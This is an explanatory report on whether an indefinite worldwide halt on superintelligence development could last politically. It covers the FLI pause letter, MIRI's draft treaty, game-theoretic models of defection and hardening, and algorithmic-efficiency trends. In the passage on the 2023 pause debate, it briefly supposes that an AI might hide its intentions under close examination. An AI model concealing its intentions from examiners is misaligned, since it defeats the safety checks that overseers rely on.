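# Could an Open-Ended Global Halt on AI Development Last Politically?

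## What an open-ended AI halt is and who has proposed one

A halt on AI development is a binding worldwide stop on developing AI beyond a set level, though existing systems may stay in use. Researchers and campaigners have called for something like it since 2023. Most want to keep superintelligence from arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and several leading companies openly aim to build it.

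The early request was for a six-month halt. Most later ones have no end date. Development would stop until superintelligence is safe to build, and there is no agreed test for when that is. Whether governments could keep such a promise for decades is at least as much a political question as a technical one. No halt is in force in December 2026 and none ever has been, so all the evidence about how long one would last is indirect. It comes from theory, opinion surveys, the way AI politics has gone so far, and treaties and bans on other things.

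### How a halt can end

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pause, which ends on a set date, so nobody can dispute when it is over. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts this among the main attractions of a time limit, but also points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the pause to prepare to develop AI rapidly once it ends.

A halt with exit criteria has stated conditions under which its limits loosen, possibly in steps, or end. Finke, who assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, calls any condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and one that ends the agreement for good a "termination condition." The distinction is thin, since a high enough cap amounts to no agreement at all. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 blog post about an online debate on pausing AI, gives the example of stopping only until governments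 have set up a regulator for the most powerful models, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. That condition would be easy to check because people could hardly dispute whether the regulator existed, even if they disagreed about how good it was.

An open-ended halt has no end date and no agreed, checkable conditions for ending it. "Until it is safe" states a purpose, but two governments acting in good faith could look at the same research and disagree about whether that purpose had been achieved. Having such a purpose still distinguishes an open-ended halt from a permanent ban. A few people want certain levels of AI never to exist, but most advocates of an open-ended halt do not, or not clearly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, perhaps the best-known advocates, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to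 favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

### From six months to decades

Public argument about a halt grew rapidly after *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who eventually numbered nearly 32,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. A footnote listed human cloning among the technologies on which society had already "hit pause".

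People remember the letter as a request for a fixed six-month pause, which is mostly fair, though it asked for "at least" six months. The signatories also wanted nobody to build powerful AI without good grounds for confidence that it would do more good than harm and that its risks would be manageable. That condition, which has no date or test, is an early form of the later proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, concedes that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and defends the pause as a way to channel political will.

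The race continued through the six months. Even among people who thought AI might destroy the world, the short pause had little support. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of the debate could not find anyone to argue for it. One objection was that chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, developers would make in a single jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to catch problems on the way. The debaters called this a compute overhang. Another objection was that the most careful companies are the most likely to obey, so the main effect of a short pause is that they lose their lead. Both objections apply to pauses that are short and weakly enforced. Someone who accepts them can either give up on pausing or ask for a much longer and stricter pause.

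Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. A week after its publication, he called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in *Pause For Thought*). At the time, most critics of the AI companies were not prepared to go nearly that far. By late 2025, many more people supported a prohibition with no end date, and MIRI had drafted a detailed agreement for one.

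Miotti (2026) repeated the call in June 2026 on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. But some people who want a US–China deal do not want an open-ended one. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the two countries ban runaway self-improvement by AI, spend a cautious decade on safety, and then reach superintelligence in 2040. AI keeps advancing throughout this slowdown, and the economy grows enormously.

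### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The backers listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By August 2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures.

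In the Statement's words, the prohibition is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in".

A government trying to apply the scientific condition would find no body assigned to judge whether it had been met, no list of disciplines whose opinion counts, and no threshold for a "broad" consensus. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. If that figure fell to 15%, a government eager to resume could cite the survey as evidence of a consensus on safety, while one eager to wait could cite it as evidence that there was none. Many of the best-informed scientists also work for companies that would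 profit if a consensus were declared. Finke expects parties with an economic stake to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition an agreement contains, regardless of the intent behind it.

The wording also requires something that tests on existing models can't settle. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a forecast about a project nobody has started yet, including how carefully the people in charge of it will behave.

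Public buy-in is vaguer still. It could mean support from the American public, the Chinese public or all of humanity, and a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote could measure it. A bare majority on one day might be enough, or a large majority might have to last several years. It is also unclear what should happen if the public changes its mind after work resumes.

The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for ending the prohibition, but not sufficient. Even if every scientist and voter on Earth were satisfied, a government could keep the prohibition in place and still comply with the Statement.

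None of this is much of a criticism of the Statement as campaigning. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces its stated aim, which was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Including a voting rule would have put off many of them. Nor did all the signatories think they were asking for a halt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, superintelligence would be treated rather like a new drug, which can't be sold until its maker proves it safe. But drug regulation has an agency, a procedure for trials and a legal standard of proof, and somebody would have to add these to the Statement's proposal.

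### The MIRI draft agreement

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all members of MIRI's technical governance team, published the most detailed attempt to turn the idea into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a complete agreement in fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join over time, under some pressure if necessary.

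The proposal's legal definition of superintelligence is an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot check for that in advance, so the proposal limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

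These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train their successors in the same way.

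Enforcement relies on controlling chips, because training at this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that only a few companies can make. Coalition members would locate the existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with a cluster just under the limit would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice, since no training run gets full speed out of its chips. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those would let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

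An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus, and each member could veto changes to the limits. A technical body under the council would propose the changes, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. A state could leave after giving notice.

Scher and colleagues write that the agreement should postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), went further and described a moratorium lasting as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", until there is justified confidence that development will not cause a catastrophe. The draft agreement suggests some conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, such as an established consensus that safety methods work, but the details "remain open to debate".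 The halt is therefore open-ended, though a standing committee could settle the criteria for ending it later. Those criteria may well be scientifically better if they are written by people who have seen the evidence. But resuming development would require both Washington and Beijing to agree at some unknown future date, and nothing in the text would oblige either of them to do so.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) do not expect anyone to sign their draft soon. The 2025 version acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and they kept that admission in the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026 under the same title.

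### What the time is for

Advocates would use the time mainly for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades, and say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for becoming confident of success. Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially. They favor a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and because leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always shorten it. They would also use the time to work on problems that would remain even if alignment proved easy, such as mass unemployment, misuse, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls the AI. MIRI also wants to use it to strengthen critical infrastructure and improve international coordination. Advanced AI development might then resume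 through a single, closely watched international project similar to CERN. Some advocates hope that genetic engineering or other means will have produced more intelligent people to run it by then.

### Erosion and hardening

All of that assumes the halt lasts until the work is done, and five pressures could end it first. The most obvious is commercial interest, since a halt would deprive companies and investors of returns they are counting on. People with money at stake would also lobby to change the rules. The public may grow impatient, especially if the halt works and there are no disasters to point to. A new government may not share its predecessor's reasons for the halt. Barnett and Scher list this as an open research question, and remark that a halt would need to be stronger than the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned three years after agreeing to it. The last pressure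 is the defection payoff, which is what a state or company expects to gain by breaking the halt while others keep to it. If that payoff grows every year, a bargain that made sense when it was signed may not make sense a decade later.

A government could also break the halt out of fear rather than greed, even if it still agreed with all the reasons for the halt. Scher and colleagues describe leaders who suspect that someone else is secretly building superintelligence despite the agreement, and who must weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

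Erosion is the gradual loss of support, compliance or scope that ends a halt before it has served its purpose. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted one way this would happen. As countries outside the agreement caught up, political pressure would grow to lift the restrictions as soon as possible, and Belrose thought that lifting them in a hurry would be the most dangerous way to do it.

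The opposite fear is that the halt will harden, staying in force after the reasons for it have lapsed. Matthew Barnett, who has no connection to the MIRI draft, raised this in the same debate. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria on genetic engineering that became permanent, and to nuclear regulation so strict that for decades almost nobody built a plant. Lobbyists can also defend a ban, and Finke expects that some actor may spend resources on keeping an agreement alive after safe development has become possible.

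How bad hardening would be depends on what superintelligence could do for people. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a safe superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He calculates how long it is worth waiting for safety to improve, and usually gets a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. But this calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom found in earlier work that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worth it for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

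David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the debate, came away doubting that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. His doubt is reasonable, but under an open-ended halt that agreement would be hard to reach. There would be no settled test for when the danger had passed, and people who still saw danger would have no reason to give way.

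## Game theory: when states would keep to a halt and when they would break it

Whether a government keeps to a halt depends a good deal on what it expects other governments to do, and game theory studies such choices. Its models can't predict how long a real halt would last, because nobody has measured what the United States or China would gain by breaking one. But they can show which assumptions the answer depends on, and how strongly.

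### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a halt is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would prefer that neither did. If AI works this way, a government should race whatever its rival does, either to win against a rival that stops or to avoid losing to one that races. A halt would then last only as long as someone enforced it.

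Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the incentives may be more favorable to cooperation than that, and more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare if the other won't. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither hunter gains by switching alone.

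Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If only your country rushes to build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%. If only your rival rushes, the chance is 60%, perhaps because you trust your own engineers more. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and neither country dominates the world that survives.

To see what follows, suppose your government gives extinction a value of 0, survival in a world it leads a value of 1, survival in a world its rival leads 0.5, and survival in a shared world 0.75. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to get there first. Carlsmith supplies only the extinction risks and the assumption that a shared world falls somewhere between the other two, so the rest is for illustration. Multiplying each value by the chance of surviving to enjoy it gives:

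| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, with a payoff of 0.68 rather than 0.50. Rushing would give you a chance at world leadership, but it would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leadership isn't worth that much to you. If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable without outside enforcement.

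Which of the two happens depends on trust. With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. That threshold isn't very demanding, but it rises quickly if the governments dislike each other. If a government values a rival-led world at only 0.2 and a shared one at 0.6, it needs to be 84% sure. If it values a rival-led world at less than about 0.11, and a shared world is still halfway between that and a world it leads, it should race even if it is certain that the rival won't. So a government can accept all of Carlsmith's risk estimates and still want to race if it thinks living under its rival would be almost as bad as dying.

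The more obvious way for restraint to fail is for one government to disbelieve the risk. Suppose it puts the chance of extinction at 1% whatever anyone does. On the table's values, rushing alone is then worth 0.99 to it and mutual restraint 0.74, so it rushes. It wouldn't even want to sign an agreement, because a race is also worth 0.74 and brings the benefits sooner. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would welcome a deal they could enforce. The other government may still believe in the danger, but once it knows that its rival will rush, its own best reply is to rush as well. A halt signed by two worried governments could therefore collapse if an election replaced one of them with a government that isn't worried.

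Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a more general model. (Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) A leading state and a lagging one each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. If both think that losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning safely, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, they are in a stag hunt. If they think it less bad still, they race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In a lopsided case, the leader is confident and cautious enough to pause, and the laggard uses the opportunity to overtake.

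The model's predictions depend on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, and those beliefs can change in either direction. Roussel and colleagues think that concern is growing and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. They also assume that a pause is perfectly safe, which makes it look slightly better than it is. Because each state chooses only once, the model can explain why governments might stop, but not whether they would still be stopped ten years later.

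### How temptation grows

Suppose a government is tempted to break the halt, perhaps because it has come to think it could build superintelligence safely if it got there first. A repeated game, in which the parties face the same choice every year and remember what happened before, is a standard way to study whether the government would still keep its word. The example below uses invented numbers.

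Let G(t) be the defection payoff in year t, which a party collects only once. Let L be what the party loses in every later year if the halt collapses, because it then has to live with a dangerous and expensive race. Governments care less about the future than about the present, so let d be the discount factor, the weight that a government gives now to something a year away. A loss next year counts as d × L, a loss the year after as d² × L, and so on for ever, which adds up to d/(1−d) × L. The party keeps to the halt as long as

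G(t) ≤ d/(1−d) × L.

If L is 1 and the temptation, G, starts at 1 and grows by 30% a year, a fairly patient government (d = 0.9) tolerates a temptation of up to 9, which G reaches after about 8.4 years. A less patient government (d = 0.8) tolerates only up to 4 and breaks the halt after about 5.3 years.

The model is useful for showing which inputs matter, but the durations themselves mean nothing, since different inputs would give different ones. Doubling L, say by threatening much harsher sanctions, extends the patient government's halt by only 2.6 years, because the temptation G, growing by 30% a year, doubles in that time. Slowing G's growth from 30% to 10% a year extends the halt from 8.4 years to about 23. If the model is even roughly right, a treaty that keeps cheating difficult will last longer than one that only punishes it severely. How fast the cost of breaking a halt is falling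 is a technical question, and people have measured parts of it.

The result reverses if L grows as fast as G, because the ratio between them then stays at 1, well within both governments' limits, and neither ever has a reason to break the halt. L could plausibly grow this way. Better chips and methods would let every state build superintelligence sooner, not only one that cheats, so the race after a collapse would be faster and more dangerous than the one the halt originally stopped. Even if L grew by only 20% a year, the patient government would keep to the halt for about 27 years, assuming it decides each year using the current value of L.

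The L in the formula is what leaders believe they would lose, though, and that could shrink while the real danger grows. After ten quiet years, a new minister may reasonably ask why inspectors are still needed. L can also fall because safety research has succeeded, in which case a government that wants to resume is right. The formula does not distinguish between these cases.

### When everyone can see the end coming

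The figure of 8.4 years in the illustration is also too high, because it depends on each party expecting the halt to last indefinitely until the moment that party breaks it. Suppose instead that both parties can work out that the halt will collapse in year nine. In year eight, a party that stays loyal can expect only one more year of benefits, worth at most 0.9, while breaking the halt now would gain it about 8, so it should break the halt that year. The other party can work this out and should break the halt in year seven, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even at the start, the gain from breaking the halt is 1 and another year of the halt is worth only 0.9, so two perfectly rational governments with these payoffs would never sign.

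This chain of reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, is fragile because both governments need to know roughly when the halt will fail, and each must know that the other knows. Real governments would be guessing. A vague expectation that the halt will fail some day does much less harm than a known date, but it can still do some. Carlsmith worries about secret research into better training methods, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre. If countries can't verify that such research has stopped, it limits how long a halt can last, and governments that expect this may trust each other less, defect early or refuse to join.

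Leaving the end date out of the treaty removes the final year that states could reason back from, but it doesn't prevent the collapse in the illustration, because the date of that collapse comes from the growth of G. A scheduled end can even make a halt safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a secret project needs time to produce results. Once the agreed restart is closer than that, there is too little time left for a secret project to overtake the other side. An open-ended halt never reaches this safer period.

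Gan's main concern is how long a country has to respond when its rival cheats. Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind, who agree to pause for three years at about the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and their total computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of perfect compliance by both sides it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and react, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

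Two countries can make up for a shorter response time with more intensive monitoring, but neither will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, enough monitoring costs at least one side more than that after 18.9 months, and from then on that side would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible from the start. A two-month delay in responding to a violation brings the point forward to 10.9 months. Agreement is harder when the rivals have equal computing power. A follower that is still six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree at all at the original cost of monitoring.

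These dates aren't forecasts, though they look alarming beside MIRI's hope for a halt lasting decades. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration and says that some of them have no basis in evidence. The dates also depend heavily on the steady growth of computing power, and the chip controls in MIRI's draft would leave a cheater with far less of it. But in every variation of the inputs in which a country starts with some time to respond, that time gets shorter as the pause goes on.

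The model also shows how the threat of punishment can fail. The usual threat behind this kind of agreement is that if one side cheats, the other will start racing again. Gan ran the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a full race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible again only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. The agreement then works for roughly four months before time runs out. A state that strongly believes in the danger loses much of its reason to cheat, but it can also become unwilling to retaliate against a state that doesn't share that belief.

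Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about such threats. They study two firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Both firms lose all future profits if a disaster happens, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a moving safety threshold. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race. In between, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and they can sustain the safer pace by threatening that if either firm departs from it, both will race forever. Patience and faster progress on safety make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because in the middle range of risk the threat no longer works if a firm can develop a model internally for long enough before its rival sees it.

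In the slowdown described in *AI 2040: Plan A*, states' firms never stop AI development for good. They advance as fast as safety allows, so their profits still grow under restraint. An open-ended halt would require more restraint and bring smaller rewards, especially if safety research stalled and the wait produced no results. That is one reason to expect a total halt to be harder to sustain than a slowdown.

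### Changes of government

All these models treat a country as a single player with fixed preferences, but a halt meant to last for decades would have to survive many changes of leader. The simplest way to represent this is to give each party a constant yearly chance of leaving for reasons of its own. If that chance is 5%, a party has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of still being in the agreement after 20 years. If two parties each face that risk independently, the chance that both are still in after 20 years is 13%, and it is more likely than not that at least one will have left before the end of the seventh year. For an even chance of keeping both for 20 years, the yearly risk for each would have to be about 1.7%. The 5% is again an illustration, and the record of actual treaty withdrawals is a better guide to the true figure.

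A government that expects its partner to eventually leave has less to lose by breaking the halt, since the halt's benefits may not last anyway. In the earlier repeated game, if there is a 5% yearly chance that the other side leaves, the patient government breaks the halt after about 6.8 years instead of 8.4.

The assumption that the two parties decide independently is hard to defend. Some shocks, such as a worldwide recession or a run of uneventful years that makes everyone doubt the danger, would hit both at once. If each party's own chance of leaving is unchanged, shared shocks make it more likely that both stay. If the two always left in the same year, both would last 20 years with probability 36%, the same as one party alone. Mutual suspicion makes it less likely that both stay, because a government that suspects its rival of preparing to leave will make preparations too. If suspicion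 raised each side's yearly chance of leaving from 5% to 7%, the chance of keeping both for 20 years would drop below 6%.

In a reply to critics of its draft agreement, MIRI concedes that if one state rushes to build superintelligence, other states with their own hardware may abandon compliance and join the race, unless they are confident they can stop it. The halt might therefore not survive the loss of one major member, so the chance that no major member leaves matters most. Adding more members with advanced AI industries lowers that chance, even though it makes the halt's coverage more complete.

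A constant 5% is also too simple. In the United States the risk would cluster around presidential elections, while China has no comparable calendar. The risk might also be highest in the first few years and then fall as ministries, inspectors and voters get used to the halt. Carlsmith cites changes of leadership as one reason to doubt that a halt could last several decades, and thinks a few years, perhaps rather longer, is a more realistic aim.

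### Countries that never join

Holdouts, states that never join the agreement, raise a different problem because the threat of ending the halt can't discipline them. Bostrom points out that without tight global enforcement, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in the secret programmes of members who cheat. In its reply, MIRI accepts most of this, granting that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's caution, that researchers might move to countries with no restrictions, and that members could secretly move their own work there. Even harmless holdouts have to be monitored, which costs money.

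MIRI answers that holdouts can't do much without chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print them. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off everyone else's supply, and the chips that holdouts already own would wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computers, and the poorer ones would also get technical help. Holdouts would face trade restrictions and bans on selling AI services to members. If any state, member or not, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, then seize or disable hardware.

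This argument is fairly convincing for a small or medium-sized country with few chips, at least while training needs so many of them. MIRI accepts that better methods developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but it expects that this would take a state short of computing power many years.

Its historical examples are less reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that outcome, but by MIRI's own account one unaligned superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, so a halt that failed even once, as the treaty did with North Korea, would not be good enough.

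Holdouts are a manageable problem as long as the two founders, the United States and China, stay in. The reply is weakest if one of them wants to leave. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would leave it open to the same escalating measures afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. That might work against a middling power. Against either founder, the remaining members would have to threaten a nuclear superpower with sabotage or seizure, and it isn't obvious that it would believe them.

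### How a halt could last too long

The models above cover agreements that fail too early and largely leave out those that outlast their purpose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see exactly how far safety has advanced, and they resume development as soon as it catches up. Under an open-ended halt, nobody has that information in a form everyone accepts. In the repeated game, the true L could fall to zero while governments still believed it was large, so they would keep the halt after the reason for it was gone.

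Bostrom suggests several ways a halt could continue indefinitely, including repeated postponement. Someone who has decided to go swimming may stand at the edge of cold water and keep thinking "not yet". A government could delay superintelligence in the same way. The risk of going ahead is immediate and the benefits come later, so every year looks like a good year to wait one more. This can happen even if each decision-maker is perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, it suits them to wait a few decades. By then, similar people have replaced them, and it suits them to wait too.

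Stigma could also make a halt hard to lift. Bostrom expects that a moratorium would be harder to lift if a mass movement won it by making the idea of superintelligence disreputable than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. This is awkward for advocates, since a popular movement may be the only thing strong enough to get a halt adopted and keep it in force.

Bostrom's third mechanism is that a tightly enforced global ban leaves no place where development continues. When one country bans a technology and its neighbour doesn't, people can see whether the neighbour comes to harm or gets rich. A worldwide ban removes that comparison. It also removes the rival whose progress might have shamed or frightened a government into changing its mind.

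Rivalry is also Bostrom's main reason for thinking that endless delay is unlikely, since competition between several powers would probably end it. The danger is greater when one actor dominates, or when an international body has wide discretion over timing. MIRI's Executive Council looks much like such a body, because it has no settled criteria to apply and each member has a veto. Suppose that superintelligence has become safe to build, and that each of the two founders has a 20% chance of being ready to say so in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that both are ready in the same year is 4%, and the halt has a 50% chance of lasting at least 17 years after it stopped being useful.

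Carlsmith describes another obstacle to ending a halt, even for governments keen to resume. An international body would have to examine how a new system works before approving it. A country that submitted its designs would have to assume that some examiners would pass its secrets to its rival. Each side might therefore prefer not to apply, and a halt could continue because nobody was willing to show that it was no longer needed.

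In the best-known estimate, from the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed, predictable expiry date. Governments could pass an indefinite ban, extend a temporary one, or regulate strictly enough to have the same effect. Barnett thought extending a temporary ban would be the natural course. If governments required proof that an AI was safe, developers might be unable to provide it for decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. The compute overhang would also grow each year, giving cautious governments another reason not to restart development.

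The estimate covers any restrictions that last more than ten years, not only permanent ones. It would count a 15-year halt that ended at exactly the right moment, so it isn't an estimate of hardening. The range is also very wide, and Barnett reached it by judgement, drawing on whether past moratoria, including those on human cloning, ended quickly. He also argued that the rewards for breaking a ban would be so large that keeping one going for more than a few decades would probably take something like a global police state. He therefore feared both that a halt might be hard to lift for a few decades and that it might then be impossible to keep unless governments did frightening things.

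### Which outcome is more likely

A halt is more likely to erode when the main rivals are closely matched, when one of them doubts the danger, and when methods of cheating improve faster than methods of inspection. It is more likely to harden when enforcement is tight, when the halt rests on moral revulsion, and when development can resume only with the consent of governments that have no agreed test for giving it.

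Much of what would stop a greedy government from leaving a halt would also hold back a government that has correctly concluded that the danger is over. Under MIRI's withdrawal rules, for example, a state that leaves has to help neutralise its large chip clusters and is still forbidden to build superintelligence, so it gains little by leaving. That is a sensible defence against the greedy government, but it binds the other one equally, which would have to persuade all the other governments before it could act. Making withdrawal easier would free that government, but it would also free the greedy one.

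Which of the two dangers is more serious depends on the scenario. If the gain from breaking a halt keeps growing by about 30% a year, and fear of a collapse doesn't grow with it, some government will break the halt long before permanence becomes a concern. A halt could harden into a permanent one only if that growth stopped or slowed a great deal. Whether that can happen depends mostly on how much control governments could get over chips and research into better training methods.

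## Technical trends: how a halt becomes cheaper to break

A cap on training compute works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the cap allows, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Chips are also getting cheaper, though more slowly than algorithms are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the gain from chips at about 1.3× a year.

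In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) writes that governments maintaining a halt would have to keep lowering the cap on training compute. Eventually, a dangerous model would need so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably no longer be feasible.

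### How fast methods improve

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error depends on its size and its training data:

error = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

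Here N_eff is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D_eff is the amount of training text, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication to represent better methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so adding the two growth rates gives a rate for compute. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a fall of about 2.7× a year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a similar range, 2× to 6×.

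These figures use data only up to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers have since made large gains from later stages, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

Most of the newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and gets a central estimate of 6× a year. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, Scher found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which makes both figures less reliable. A critic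 argued that two unusually inefficient models were driving the result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell only to 44×. Allowing for other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, now guesses about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

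| Source | What the figure covers | Fall in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Ho | All training, best guess | 10× | 2.0 years |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, best guess | 20× | 1.5 years |

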